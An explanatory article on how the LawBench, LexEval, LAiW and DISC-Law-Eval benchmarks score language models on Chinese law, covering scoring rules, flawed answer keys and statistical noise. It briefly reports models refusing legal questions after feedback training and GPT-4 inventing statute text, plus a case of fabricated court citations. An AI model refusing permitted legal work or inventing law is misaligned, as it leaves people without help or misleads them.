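# How LawBench, LexEval, LAiW and DISC-Law-Eval measure the reliability of language models in law, and what they leave untested

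## What is a legal benchmark, and what would make a model reliable in law?

A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous body of writing, that writes text in reply to text. Lawyers use such models for research and drafting, some courts use them to sort incoming cases and prepare documents, and members of the public ask them for advice. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, survey these uses and ask which legal tasks the models can perform reliably. Researchers usually try to answer that question by comparing models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A legal benchmark draws its questions from bar examinations, court judgments, requests for advice and similar material.

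Four collections of such questions, or suites, have shaped the testing of models on Chinese law. *LawBench* (2023), from Nanjing University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, has 20 tasks with 500 questions each. *DISC-LawLLM* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University, introduces a legal model together with DISC-Law-Eval, which has 2,563 multiple-choice examination questions and 300 open ones. *LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a project led from Sichuan University, has 14 tasks with about 11,600 questions. *LexEval* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2024), from Tsinghua University, is the largest of the four, with 23 tasks and 14,150 questions.

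China has a civil law system, in which judges decide cases mainly by applying written codes and statutes. In common law countries, such as England and the United States, judges also reason from earlier decisions in similar cases, and the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones. This difference affects what a test should contain. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in the conference version of *LawBench* that a model for Chinese law must above all connect the facts of a case to the right statute article, whereas a model for American law must, for example, recognise when one judgment overrules another. They overstate the contrast by placing all the earlier non-Chinese benchmarks in common law jurisdictions, since two of them come from South Korea and Switzerland, which are civil law countries.

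### From a question to a score

One LawBench question is about which law decides whether a marriage was valid when a Chinese court hears a divorce case with a foreign element. The options are the law of (A) the place where the couple married, (B) their home country, (C) the place where they live and (D) the court. The right answer is A.

The researchers place this question inside a prompt, the full text that the model receives. LawBench's instruction tells the model to choose one letter and write it between a label and an end marker. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds a worked example with its answer, which LawBench draws at random from outside the test set and places between the instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt has several examples. LexEval uses three for each task, and DISC-Law-Eval uses four for questions with a single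 right answer and five for questions that may have more. LAiW uses only zero-shot prompts.

Suppose the model replies that the validity of a marriage follows the law of the place where it happened, so the answer is A. A program then has to find the answer in that sentence, a step called answer extraction. For multiple-choice tasks, the LawBench program collects every permitted option that occurs in the reply. Here it finds only A, which matches the answer key, and awards the point. Had the model stated the same correct rule but written that the answer is A and not B, the program would have collected two letters, which Fei and colleagues always mark wrong on a single-choice question. Had the model stated the rule but left out the letter, the program would have found nothing, and LawBench would have awarded no point and recorded an abstention, as if the model had refused to answer.

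Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. On this task, Qwen-1.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 382 of 500 questions correctly with zero-shot prompts (76.4 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 276 (55.2 per cent). LawBench's overall score is a macro-average, meaning the mean of the task scores, so every task counts equally whatever its size or metric. Since there are 20 tasks, Qwen's score on this one contributes 3.82 points to its overall score of 56.26.

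That overall figure averages scores that measure different things, so it does not mean that Qwen answered 56 per cent of the questions correctly. It includes a 29.13 for reciting statute articles, which measures overlap of wording, and an 81.32 for predicting prison terms, which measures how close the predicted term was to the real sentence. An overall figure also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Dai and colleagues average the tasks within each of three levels and then average the levels, so a task in the smallest level, which has three tasks, counts twice as much as one in the largest, which has six.

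### F1 and ROUGE-L

Plain accuracy works badly when a question has several right answers. One LawBench task asks for all the labels, out of twenty, that fit a sentence about a marital dispute. In the sample question, a man sues for his share of a down payment on a building, and the correct labels are "division of real estate" and "joint property". Suppose a model answers "division of real estate", "joint debt" and "child support". One of its three labels is right, so its precision is 1/3. It has found one of the two correct labels, so its recall is 1/2. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.40. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. A model that listed all twenty labels would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18.

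All four suites need a different measure for written answers, and three of them rely on ROUGE scores, which compare a model's text with a reference text. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the model's text, and recall is the same length divided by the length of the reference. The common balanced form of ROUGE-L combines the two as F1 does.

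If the reference answer is "the guarantor is not liable for the interest", a model that writes "the guarantor is liable for the interest" scores 0.93 on ROUGE-L, because all seven of its words appear in the same order among the reference's eight. A model that writes "interest falls outside what the guarantor must pay" scores 0.25, because only "the guarantor" matches in order. Yet the second answer is correct, and the first is wrong and would cost the guarantor money. Real answers are longer, and a single missing word seldom matters so much, but the weakness is general, and Fei and colleagues concede that ROUGE-L may agree poorly with human judgments of quality. DISC-Law-Eval avoids word overlap by having GPT-3.5 grade the open answers from 1 to 5 against a reference.

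### What "reliable" can mean

The most familiar sense of reliability is being right on average, which accuracy measures directly. Most legal uses require it, but Hu and colleagues point out that a model can reach the correct result through invalid reasoning. A multiple-choice answer does not show the reasoning, which a lawyer needs to defend the result in court.

A reliable model would also be consistent, giving the same answer when a user repeats or rewords a question. An average score can hide a lot of inconsistency. If a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong on Monday and a completely different 20 wrong on Tuesday, it scores 80 both days even though its answers to 40 questions have changed. Consistency under rewording matters most for the public, who, as Hu and colleagues note, often describe their own cases vaguely or incompletely.

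A reliable adviser also recognises when not to answer, because the facts are missing or the law is unclear. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one gives confident wrong answers and the other replies that it cannot tell. Their accuracy is the same, but a client would be much safer with the second. LawBench reports an abstention rate, the share of questions for which the program could extract no answer. This rate does not measure good judgement about when to answer, because it counts careful refusals together with replies in the wrong format. Fei and colleagues treat a low rate as a sign that a model follows instructions well. When they built their reading comprehension task from the data of the China AI and Law Challenge (CAIL), a yearly contest, they also removed the unanswerable questions, where declining to answer would have been right.

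A reliable model would also avoid rare but grave errors, above all inventing law. Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked to recite Chinese statutes, sometimes replied that a law did not exist and sometimes made up its text. Average scores barely reflect such errors when they are infrequent. A model that invented an authority once in 200 answers would do so two or three times in a 500-question task and lose about half a point of accuracy, the same as if it had confused neighbouring articles two or three times. A law firm that asked it 10,000 questions a year would receive about 50 answers with invented authorities. Hu and colleagues list legal hallucination, the usual name for this kind of fabrication, among the problems that nobody had evaluated systematically by January 2026.

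### What a wrong answer costs

A model's errors can waste a court's time and weaken its legitimacy. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk. Recital 61 bases this on the right to a fair trial and the dangers of bias, error and opacity (quoted in Corbo, 2026, *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*). A client can lose the whole case. On 5 February 2026, in the trademark dispute *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla of a federal court in New York entered default judgment against a company because of its lawyer's filings. The lawyer's brief had cited at least thirteen cases that did not exist and attributed false quotations to eight real ones. When the judge ordered him to explain, his response included another false quotation, and a later draft brief cited another non-existent case.

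The company had written none of this. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), the judge answers that the law binds a party to its lawyer's acts. She also took into account the resources the court and the other parties had spent investigating the citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports a later order, apparently in the same case, that the lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the colleagues who had uncovered the problem.

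Failla said that she did not object to the use of AI and that the lawyer's offence was refusing to check. The same New York court had taken that position in 2023, in the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* in *Mata v. Avianca*, an earlier case involving non-existent judgments. A conscientious lawyer with access to a legal database would have caught every invented case. The danger is greater for people without such access or training, who cannot tell a real authority from an invented one. In a civil law country, the closest equivalent of a fabricated precedent is a fabricated statute article, which GPT-4 produced in the LawBench recitations.

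### Whether the test gives the same score twice

All of these senses describe the model, but a benchmark's score may also change when the test is run again. Most models choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to reduce this variation. Fei and colleagues ran ChatGPT and GPT-4 at the default of 0.7, then repeated the test at 0 and found only small changes, which did not affect their conclusions. They also report that results varied with the worked example they chose for the prompt.

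Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model's score more repeatable but doesn't make the model more reliable. The model may give the same wrong answer every time, and it may still contradict itself when a user rewords the question or raises the temperature. A test that uses each question once, in one wording, cannot detect either kind of contradiction.

The precision of a score also depends on the number of questions. If the questions are a random sample of those the researchers might have asked, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For Qwen's 76.4 per cent on 500 questions, this is 1.9 points, so another sample of the same size would usually give a score within about four points. On LexEval's smallest task, which has 100 questions, a score near 50 per cent could easily change by ten points. A gap of two or three points between models on a single task is therefore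 weak evidence that one is better, although the evidence is somewhat stronger when both have answered the same questions.

When a model grades answers, its scores for the same answer can vary too. Yue and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade each answer repeatedly and took the mean. Averaging reduces the random part of the grader's error, but it would not remove a consistent preference, such as one for longer or more confident answers.

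## What does LawBench test, and how does it score answers?

LawBench scores every reply with a program that applies fixed rules, rather than with a model judge, so the same reply always earns the same score. Anyone can trace a result because the researchers released the questions, the models' replies and the scoring program. But the scores depend on wording, so on some tasks a model can gain points without doing the legal work.

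Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) released the first edition of *LawBench* in September 2023, with results for 51 models. The conference edition appeared in November 2024 with the same 20 tasks but results for only 21 models.

### Twenty tasks on three levels

LawBench sorts its tasks using Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that runs from remembering through understanding, applying, analysing and evaluating to creating. It keeps only the first three levels, which it calls memorization, understanding and application. The LawBench paper explains that the higher levels are hard to tell apart, but they cover a good deal of a lawyer's work, such as weighing two readings of a contract or drafting a defence.

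The target of 500 questions per task follows LegalBench, an American benchmark, and takes into account how long it takes to test a model. Only two tasks, article recitation and consultation, use newly gathered material, while the others mostly sample existing collections. Nine tasks use data from the CAIL contests, four of them from the same set of criminal judgments from 2018. Two use JEC-QA, a collection of questions from China's national judicial examination, and two use LEVEN, a set of court documents annotated for events. The remaining material comes from LAIC, a second legal AI contest, and from public datasets and open-source projects. The table gives the source and measure for each task, with the zero-shot scores of the two leading models in the 2024 edition.

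| Level | Task | Material | Measure | Qwen-1.5-72B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Article recitation | National law database | ROUGE-L | 29.13 | 15.38 |
| | Knowledge questions | Judicial examination | Accuracy | 76.40 | 55.20 |
| Understanding | Document proofreading | CAIL 2022 | F0.5 | 35.01 | 12.53 |
| | Dispute focus | LAIC 2021 | F1 | 48.60 | 41.65 |
| | Marital disputes | AI Studio dataset | F1 | 62.05 | 69.79 |
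| | Issue topic | CrimeKgAssistant project | Accuracy | 39.00 | 44.00 |
| | Reading comprehension | CAIL 2019 | Word-level F1 | 66.47 | 56.50 |
| | Named entities | CAIL 2022 | Soft F1 | 75.53 | 76.60 |
| | Opinion summarization | CAIL 2021 | ROUGE-L | 34.81 | 37.92 |
| | Argument mining | CAIL 2022 | Accuracy | 54.40 | 61.20 |
| | Event detection | LEVEN | F1 | 70.55 | 78.82 |
| | Trigger words | LEVEN | Soft F1 | 43.29 | 65.09 |
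| Application | Article from case facts | CAIL 2018 | F1 | 72.42 | 52.47 |
| | Article from a scenario | LawGPT project | ROUGE-L | 29.67 | 27.54 |
| | Charge prediction | CAIL 2018 | F1 | 57.07 | 41.99 |
| | Prison term, without article text | CAIL 2018 | nLog-distance | 81.32 | 82.62 |
| | Prison term, with article text | CAIL 2018 | nLog-distance | 79.95 | 81.91 |
| | Case analysis | Judicial examination | Accuracy | 70.40 | 48.60 |
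| | Criminal damages | LAIC 2021 | Accuracy | 74.80 | 77.60 |
| | Consultation | Hualv, an advice website | ROUGE-L | 24.30 | 19.65 |

Many of the tasks share a source, so they are less independent than their number suggests. A model that is good at judicial examination questions, for instance, scores better on two tasks. Some of the material also has little to do with law. The sample for opinion summarization is a newspaper report of a fire at a company in Shanghai, and the reference summary stays close to the report's opening sentence.

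ChatGPT wrote the questions for one task, finding the article that fits a scenario. An open-source project called LawGPT gave ChatGPT statute provisions and had it write a scenario and a question for each. The LawBench researchers hand-picked 5,000 pairs with accurate answers and built the test from those that concerned 252 core provisions. In the sample question, a company's board appoints one of its directors as manager, and the model must name the provision that allows this. The answer is Article 114 of the Company Law, which has nearly the same wording as the question.

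A scenario written to fit a provision contains little beyond the facts needed to apply it. Real clients leave out some of those facts and add irrelevant ones, and several articles may apply to their problem. ChatGPT, which was also among the models tested, scored 31.30 on this task against 27.54 for GPT-4. This was one of only two tasks on which it beat GPT-4. The familiar style of the scenarios may have helped ChatGPT, but LexiLaw, a small legal-specific model, scored higher than both with 35.78.

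Fei and colleagues expect a model to acquire the lower-level skills before it can excel at the higher ones. The scores do not support a more specific prediction in the 2024 edition of *LawBench*, that a model with a poor memory for law will also do badly at matching the facts of a case to an article. Wisdom-Interrogatory, a legal-specific model, recited articles better than any other model (43.05) but scored only 32.84 at matching facts to articles. InternLM2-20B, a general Chinese model, scored only 11.95 at reciting articles but 69.98 at matching. A model can evidently associate theft with the right article number without being able to reproduce the article.

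### Four tasks in full

Article recitation is LawBench's most direct test of memory. The model must reply with only the content of an article named in the prompt, such as Article 257 of the Criminal Law. Under the reference answer, anyone who uses violence to interfere with another person's freedom to marry faces up to two years in prison or detention, and two to seven years if the victim dies. The questions cover 152 laws, which the researchers chose with help from students who had a legal background. LawBench scores replies with ROUGE-L, so a reply that gave the maximum as five years instead of two but was otherwise word-perfect would lose only a point or two out of 100.

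In dispute focus identification, the model reads both sides' claims in a civil case and must choose the central issue in dispute from 16 labels, such as "property division" and "breach of contract". In the sample, a father sues his son over a home in Beijing. He says his son tricked him into signing a contract of sale and never paid the price. The son replies that his father signed willingly, that he paid in full, and that the other children are manipulating a confused old man. The correct label is "contract effectiveness", meaning whether the contract is valid.

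The inputs for this task run up to 4,364 characters. The researchers limited the input to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut any excess from the end. In this sample the reply of the son, who is the defendant, comes last, so a cut would remove his side of the case. The risk is small, since only 15 of the questions exceed 2,048 characters with their instruction.

A bigger problem is that the models may not all have answered the same questions. GPT-4's score of 41.65 is impossible with 500 questions but matches 202 correct answers out of 485. Qwen's 48.60 is 243 out of 500. Stanford's AIMS Lab counts 496 questions in this task and reports on its *LawBench* page that the zero-shot replies came from an older ordering of the file, leaving 12 questions without a zero-shot answer.

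In LawBench's charge prediction task, the model reads the facts of a criminal case and must reply with only the name of the charge. In the sample case, a man collected insurance payments for two car accidents he had invented, and the correct answer is insurance fraud. LawBench scores this task with F1 because 164 of the 500 cases have more than one charge. The scoring program searches the reply for every charge name on its list. The Chinese name for insurance fraud contains the name for ordinary fraud, so a literal search would find two charges in the correct answer and give it an F1 of 0.67. Neither edition describes a safeguard against this.

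*LawBench* reports that GPT-4 identified common crimes such as theft and robbery precisely but had trouble with rarer ones such as insurance fraud and forging financial documents. GPT-4's average score does not show this difference, which would matter to a court because a model that is dependable on theft may not be dependable on rarer crimes.

In the sample question for criminal damages calculation, a man steals 26 chickens from three villagers, the local price office values them at 2,094 yuan, and the model must state the total amount of money involved. This question requires no calculation because the text already gives the total. The scoring program collects every number in the reply and awards the point if any of them equals the correct amount. Fei and colleagues adopted this rule because models often wrote out their working even when told to give only the result.

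Under a literal reading of the rule, a model could also score by copying out the paragraph about the chickens. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat-70B answered only 10 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and scored 14.71 overall, yet it scored 42.40 on damages. The lenient rule may explain part of that, although a model that writes out a correct sum has also done the calculation. Repeating the question did not guarantee a high score. Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a Chinese model, tended to paraphrase the question instead of answering it, and scored 12.80.

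### Finding the answer in the reply

The damages rule is much more lenient than the one for single-choice questions, which gives no point if the reply contains a second option. The rule for naming articles of the Criminal Law falls between the two in strictness. The program splits the reply at the Chinese comma used in lists and takes the first number in each piece. It correctly extracts 196 from "Article 196 of the Criminal Law", but from "Under the 1997 Criminal Law, Article 196" it would extract 1997, which matches no article.

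LawBench scores the whole reply, without extracting an answer from it, on six tasks: recitation, proofreading, reading comprehension, summarization, finding an article for a scenario, and consultation. Polite introductions and explanations therefore lower the score. In reading comprehension, for example, the model answers a question about a court document and is scored by F1 over the individual words. If the reference is "Si, Li" and the model replies "Si and Li borrowed the money", two of its six words are right, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.50. The 2024 edition of *LawBench* attributes Qwen's lead over GPT-4 on this task (66.47 to 56.50) to its shorter replies, since both models answered reasonably well.

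The abstention rate covers the other 14 tasks. GPT-4 abstained on 1.50 per cent of zero-shot questions, Qwen-1.5-72B on 2.61 per cent and the legal-specific LexiLaw on 7.90 per cent. Because the rate excludes recitation and consultation, it does not capture refusals on the tasks where a member of the public would be most likely to meet one. A model that declined to recite an article would get a ROUGE-L score near zero, as would a model that made up the text in its own words, and the abstention rate would count neither.

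Fei and colleagues report that further training on human feedback made some models refuse more legal questions, and they warn that such training may be counterproductive for legal work. However, their results for Meta's LLaMA-2 models are mixed. The chat version scored lower than the plain version at 7B (7.16 against 11.69) but higher at 13B (14.64 against 9.78).

Some of the lowest scores reflect only the form of the reply. Fuzi-Mingcha, a legal-specific model, scored 7.80 per cent on four-option knowledge questions, where blind guessing would get about 25, because it tended to answer in its own words instead of choosing a letter. The researchers acknowledge that their hand-written rules can fail to match a reply. They adjusted each instruction until most of the models they tried answered in the required format, and they call the resulting scores a lower bound on what the models can do.

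### Credit for partly right answers

In proofreading, the model corrects a sentence from a legal document and is scored by F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall: F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall). Suppose a sentence contains two errors. One model corrects one of them and changes nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall 1/2. Another corrects both but also makes two needless changes, so its precision is 1/2 and its recall 1. F1 is 0.67 for both models, but F0.5 is 0.83 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Favoring precision makes sense for legal documents, where a needless change can alter the meaning. This weighting is also why GPT-4 scored only 12.53, since it often corrected the errors but also rewrote sound passages.

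ROUGE-L suits consultation much less well. The questions come from users of Hualv, and the references are the replies posted there, with the legal basis attached. In the sample, a user asks how long the police may take to issue their report on a fatal traffic accident. The reference gives ten days from the inspection of the scene, adds a separate rule for hit-and-run cases and then quotes the regulation at length. Reference answers in this task average 395 characters. A model that replied in 40 characters, all of them in the reference and in the right order, would have a recall of about 10% and a balanced ROUGE-L of about 18 out of 100, which is close to GPT-4's average. Qwen scored highest of the 21 models, at 24.30.

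A model could score 20 with sound, brief advice or with bad, long advice that uses the usual phrases. Fei and colleagues write that they used ROUGE-L for convenience, and they planned to train a model to grade such answers or to try an existing one.

### How a wrong prison term scores above 80

Two tasks ask for the length of a prison sentence. In one of them the prompt also contains the text of the article that applies. The researchers removed cases with a life sentence or the death penalty. To score a prediction they use the normalised log distance, or nLog-distance, and both editions define it only in words: take the logarithm of the difference between the predicted and the real term, then rescale the result so that it lies between 0 and 1. No formula accompanies this description. The usual way to write a measure of this kind is

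score = 1 − |ln(p + 1) − ln(t + 1)| ÷ ln(M + 1),

where p is the predicted term in months, t is the term the court imposed, and M is the longest term on the scale. The value of M is an assumption here, but it makes little difference. Suppose that the model predicts 12 months and the court imposed 24. The difference between ln 13 and ln 25 is 0.65. If M is 15 years, the divisor is 5.20 and the score is 0.87. If M is 25 years, the score is 0.89. A prediction that is wrong by half thus earns nearly nine tenths of the credit.

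Under the formula above, GPT-4's average of 82.62 means that its predictions were typically off by a factor of about two and a half, roughly 30 months where the court imposed 12. The description could also mean taking the logarithm of the difference in months, but the published scores make that reading implausible. On that reading, GPT-4 would typically have come within two months of the real sentence on a 15-year scale. XVERSE-13B, a Chinese model without instruction training that got none of the examination questions right in the 2023 edition, would typically have come within three.

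The formula also makes weak and strong models score close together. A program that ignored the facts and always answered "12 months" would score at least 0.77 on every case in which the real sentence was between three months and three years. The paper's two sample cases ended in sentences of 10 and 4 months, and the program would score about 0.97 and 0.82 on them. In the 2024 results for the task without the article text, 16 of the 21 models scored between 67 and 83 out of 100. Most of the five below that range had trouble producing a usable answer. Ziya-LLaMA-13B, for example, scored 0.97 out of 100 because many of its replies consisted of meaningless characters. Scores on this task depend mainly on whether a model replies with a plausible number of months.

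Most models predicted prison terms no better when the prompt included the text of the article, and GPT-4's score fell slightly, from 82.62 to 81.91. Fei and colleagues infer that models cannot make good use of retrieved law. They may be right, but the score would hardly change even if models could. In the sample case for this task, a man broke into a neighbour's home and received four months, under an article that allows at most three years. A prediction of four years, which the article rules out, would still earn more than half the points. Counting the predictions that fell within the legal range would have been a more direct test.

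### Results in 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 led the September 2023 edition with a zero-shot average of 52.35, followed by ChatGPT with 42.15 and StableBeluga2 with 39.23. In the 2024 edition, Qwen-1.5-72B led with 56.26, while GPT-4's average was unchanged. Qwen-1.5-72B also ranked above GPT-4 when the prompt included one worked example. Both models are long out of date, and their results are now useful mainly for understanding the test.

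Legal-specific models did poorly in both editions. In 2023 general models took the first six places, and the best legal model, Fuzi-Mingcha, scored 33.05. Further training on legal text still helped. ChatLaw-13B scored 32.76, against 17.99 for its base model, Ziya-LLaMA-13B, and Wisdom-Interrogatory scored 31.41, against 15.09 for its base model, Baichuan-7B. Fei and colleagues conclude that the developers started from weak models and would have done better with stronger ones.

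The other cause was that the developers had trained these models largely on legal questions and answers, so the models treated other kinds of task as requests for advice. Lawyer-LLaMA did this when it had to sort users' questions into 20 topics, and it scored 4.40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers suspected that contamination explained Fuzi-Mingcha's one very high score, 97.59 in reading comprehension.

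The 2024 comparison was also somewhat unfair to the legal models. All six dated from June to September 2023, while the newest general models came out between February and April 2024. InternLM2-7B scored 45.80 and Wisdom-Interrogatory, a legal model of similar size, scored 31.41, but part of that gap may come from half a year of general progress. Developers have since closed some of the gap. *InternLM-Law* (2025) reports that a newer legal model outperformed all its counterparts in an evaluation that included the 20 LawBench tasks.

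### What the overall score can mean

The macro-average of the 20 tasks is good enough for coarse comparisons. If one model averages 52 and another 7 under the same prompts and scoring program, the first is clearly better at following Chinese instructions about legal texts, and no reasonable reweighting of the tasks would reverse the order.

A small gap between two models can depend on which tasks are counted and how they are weighted. Qwen-1.5-72B finished 3.91 points ahead of GPT-4, but each model was ahead on exactly ten tasks. Without the two sets of examination questions and the proofreading task, which account for 3.27 of those points, the lead shrinks to less than a point. Averaging the three levels instead of the 20 tasks, as the LAiW team does, would have widened it to 7.7 points, because the two memorization tasks, on which Qwen did much better, would have made up a third of the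 score. None of these ways of averaging is obviously right.

Although the tasks are weighted equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. Among the 21 models, consultation scores ran from 0.36 to 24.30, so the task could move a model's average by at most 1.2 points. Reading comprehension scores ran from 4.90 to 97.59 and could move it by 4.6. Advising clients is surely closer to what people want from a legal model than picking names out of a judgment, yet it counts for about a quarter as much in the ranking. The two prison-term tasks add about eight points to the average of nearly every model that replies with a number, so they raise those models' averages without doing much to separate them. XVERSE-13B got 7.1 of its 13.55 points from these two tasks.

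The same two prison-term tasks also distort the comparison between levels. In the 2024 results, Qwen scored higher on application (61.24) than on understanding (52.97). Without the prison-term tasks, its application average falls to 54.8. GPT-4's falls from 54.05 to 44.6, well below its 54.41 for understanding.

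## What do LexEval and DISC-Law-Eval test?

LawBench's overall score mixes accuracy, F1, word overlap and a logarithmic distance. Li and colleagues think such mixtures make it harder to compare models, so LexEval uses only two measures: accuracy for 19 multiple-choice tasks and ROUGE-L for four writing tasks. DISC-Law-Eval, a year older, also consists mostly of multiple-choice questions, but a language model grades its written answers.

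### LexEval's six levels

LexEval starts from Bloom's taxonomy, as LawBench does, and adapts it to legal work. Its first two levels, memorization and understanding, resemble LawBench's. Logic inference covers drawing conclusions from facts and rules, such as naming the charge that fits a case. Discrimination here means judging legal material, such as deciding which of four earlier cases most resembles a new one. Generation covers writing, and ethic covers bias, morality and privacy. LexEval does not claim that a model has to master the levels in order.

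The table gives the size of each level and the mean zero-shot score on its tasks for three of the 38 models. GPT-4 came first, Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat came second, and Fuzi-Mingcha came ninth, the best result among nine legal-specific models. The generation scores are ROUGE-L, so they are not comparable with the percentages in the other rows.

| Level | Tasks | Questions | Content | GPT-4 | Qwen-14B-Chat | Fuzi-Mingcha |
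|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 3 | 1,800 | Concepts, text of articles, changes in the law | 27.8 | 26.0 | 14.9 |
| Understanding | 5 | 1,900 | Legal elements, facts shown by evidence, reading comprehension, relations, named entities | 79.8 | 81.2 | 44.6 |
| Logic inference | 6 | 4,400 | Charge, article, penalty, multi-step exam questions, calculation, opposing arguments | 59.9 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
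| Discrimination | 2 | 800 | Similar cases, errors in documents | 37.5 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
| Generation | 4 | 2,750 | Summaries, judicial analysis, translation, open exam questions | 23.2 | 28.0 | 31.1 |
| Ethic | 3 | 2,500 | Bias, morality, privacy | 65.4 | 44.7 | 16.3 |
| All | 23 | 14,150 | | 52.4 | 48.6 | 30.2 |

### Where LexEval's questions come from

Existing datasets supplied 7,100 of the questions, in eleven tasks. Most come from CAIL, JEC-QA and LeCaRD, a collection of criminal judgments for research on finding similar cases. Another 1,000 questions, in two tasks, come from the national examination that lawyers, judges and prosecutors in China must pass. JEC-QA's questions also come from this examination, which brings the examination's total to 1,500.

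Li and colleagues hired 18 legal experts to write the questions for the other ten tasks, because no suitable datasets existed. All 18 had passed the national examination. Each wrote 100 trial questions, and only those with an approval rate of at least 90 per cent could continue. Reviewers with doctorates in law then checked every question, and the experts settled disagreements by discussion. The project paid 70 US cents for each approved question.

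The published question counts do not quite agree. Li and colleagues report 6,250 new questions, but the ten tasks contain 6,050. Stanford's AIMS Lab, which has republished the model answers that Li and colleagues collected, counts 12,468 multiple-choice questions, while the task sizes in the paper add up to 11,400. A newer model run on the released files may therefore be tested on a somewhat different set of questions from the one used for the published scores.

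The approval rule shows that reviewers accepted a question. Agreement among independent experts on the answer would be stronger evidence, but the paper gives no figure for it. Two of the printed samples are doubtful. In one, the model must name the article that applies to a man who sold 0.7 grams of methamphetamine. The answer key gives Article 490 of the Criminal Law, which has only 452 articles. The correct one, Article 347 on drug trafficking, is among the other options. The error is probably in the paper rather than the data, since Qwen-14B-Chat scored 91.0 on this task.

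The other doubtful sample quotes a judgment that declares a man "guilty of theft", and the model must pick the correct statements about it. The correct answers in the key are that the judgment specifies no punishment and that it omits the punishment's type and length. Two other statements, that the judgment does not mention compensation and that it does not mention the right to appeal, seem just as true but are marked wrong, so a careful lawyer could choose all four and get no credit.

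### What multiple choice gains and loses

Because the model answers with letters, one program can grade all 19 tasks by the same measure, accuracy, and later teams can add tasks without inventing new measures. But the model only has to recognise the right answer. In LexEval's legal rule task, it picks which of four passages is a given article, such as Article 645 of the Civil Code, whereas LawBench makes a model write out an article of the law from memory.

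The wrong options determine how much easier this makes a question. For charge prediction, Li and colleagues used cases from CAIL 2018, as the LawBench team did, and picked the wrong charges at random. In the sample question, a man is caught stealing an electric tricycle, and the options besides theft include embezzlement and assembling a crowd to cause a disturbance. GPT-4 scored 80.3 on this task but 41.99 on LawBench's version, where it had to name the charge itself. The questions and the measures also differ, so the options do not explain the whole gap. But random options will seldom include the similar charges that make real cases hard.

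ChatGPT wrote the incorrect answer options for the questions on reading comprehension, relation extraction and named entities. One of these options classifies a vegetable market as stolen currency. GPT-4 scored 94.0 on reading comprehension and 96.2 on named entities, which leaves little room to tell stronger models apart.

The penalty task always offers the same five choices: three bands of fixed terms (up to 10 years, 10 to 25 and 25 to 80), a life sentence and the death penalty. Chinese law caps fixed prison terms at 25 years, so "years" is probably a mistranslation of "months". ChatGPT's score of 23.0 is also evidence for months, because if the unit were years, the first option would be right for nearly every ordinary theft.

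Questions about similar cases average 4,502 characters, and more than half of the 38 models accepted at most 2,048 tokens. When a question was too long, Li and colleagues cut text from the middle, where the candidate cases appear, so some models may have had to choose between cases they could not read. GPT-4 accepted 8,192 tokens but still scored only 35.8.

Multiple choice also gives low scores to models that reply in prose. Wisdom-Interrogatory, one of the better legal-specific models on LawBench, came last on LexEval with 7.0. It averaged about 4 per cent on the multiple-choice tasks, which is worse than guessing, yet it came within a point of GPT-4 on three of the four writing tasks. It probably gave legal advice when told to pick an option.

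ROUGE-L has the same weakness in the writing tasks as in LawBench. In judicial analysis, the model receives the facts of a case and writes the part of the judgment that applies the law to them. Baichuan-7B-base, a model without chat training that ranked 24th overall, scored highest at 30.4, while GPT-4 scored 16.0. A model can evidently do very well here by simply continuing a text in the style of a Chinese judgment. Fuzi-Mingcha's high mean for generation comes from one task, summaries from CAIL 2020, on which it scored 57.8 and no other model scored above 33.9. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists CAIL among Fuzi-Mingcha's training sources, so contamination may explain the result.

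Li and colleagues acknowledge that ROUGE-L may not fully reflect how well a model performs in law. *LegalOne* (2026), which introduces a family of legal models, keeps LexEval's writing tasks but grades them with a large Qwen model instead of ROUGE-L. It also runs its tests at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 0, so its LexEval scores are not comparable with the original ones.

### Sample questions and the level of chance

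One question from the legal evolution task has four statements about the age of criminal responsibility: (A) the provisions have never changed, (B) they were basically the same in the 1979 and 1997 Criminal Laws, (C) Amendment XI lowered the age to 12, and (D) the 1997 law lowered it to 14. The answer key gives B and C as correct. But C is true only with a qualification, because children of 12 and 13 are liable only for a few very grave crimes, and only if the country's highest prosecution office approves. A model that takes this into account might reject C and lose the point.

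The instruction does not specify how many options are correct. In the scoring procedure the AIMS Lab adopted from Li and colleagues, the letters in the reply must match the key exactly, so B alone earns nothing. When one of four options is correct, a model that picks a single letter at random has a 25 per cent chance of being right. If it must also guess how many letters to give, there are 15 possible replies, and its chance falls to 6.7 per cent.

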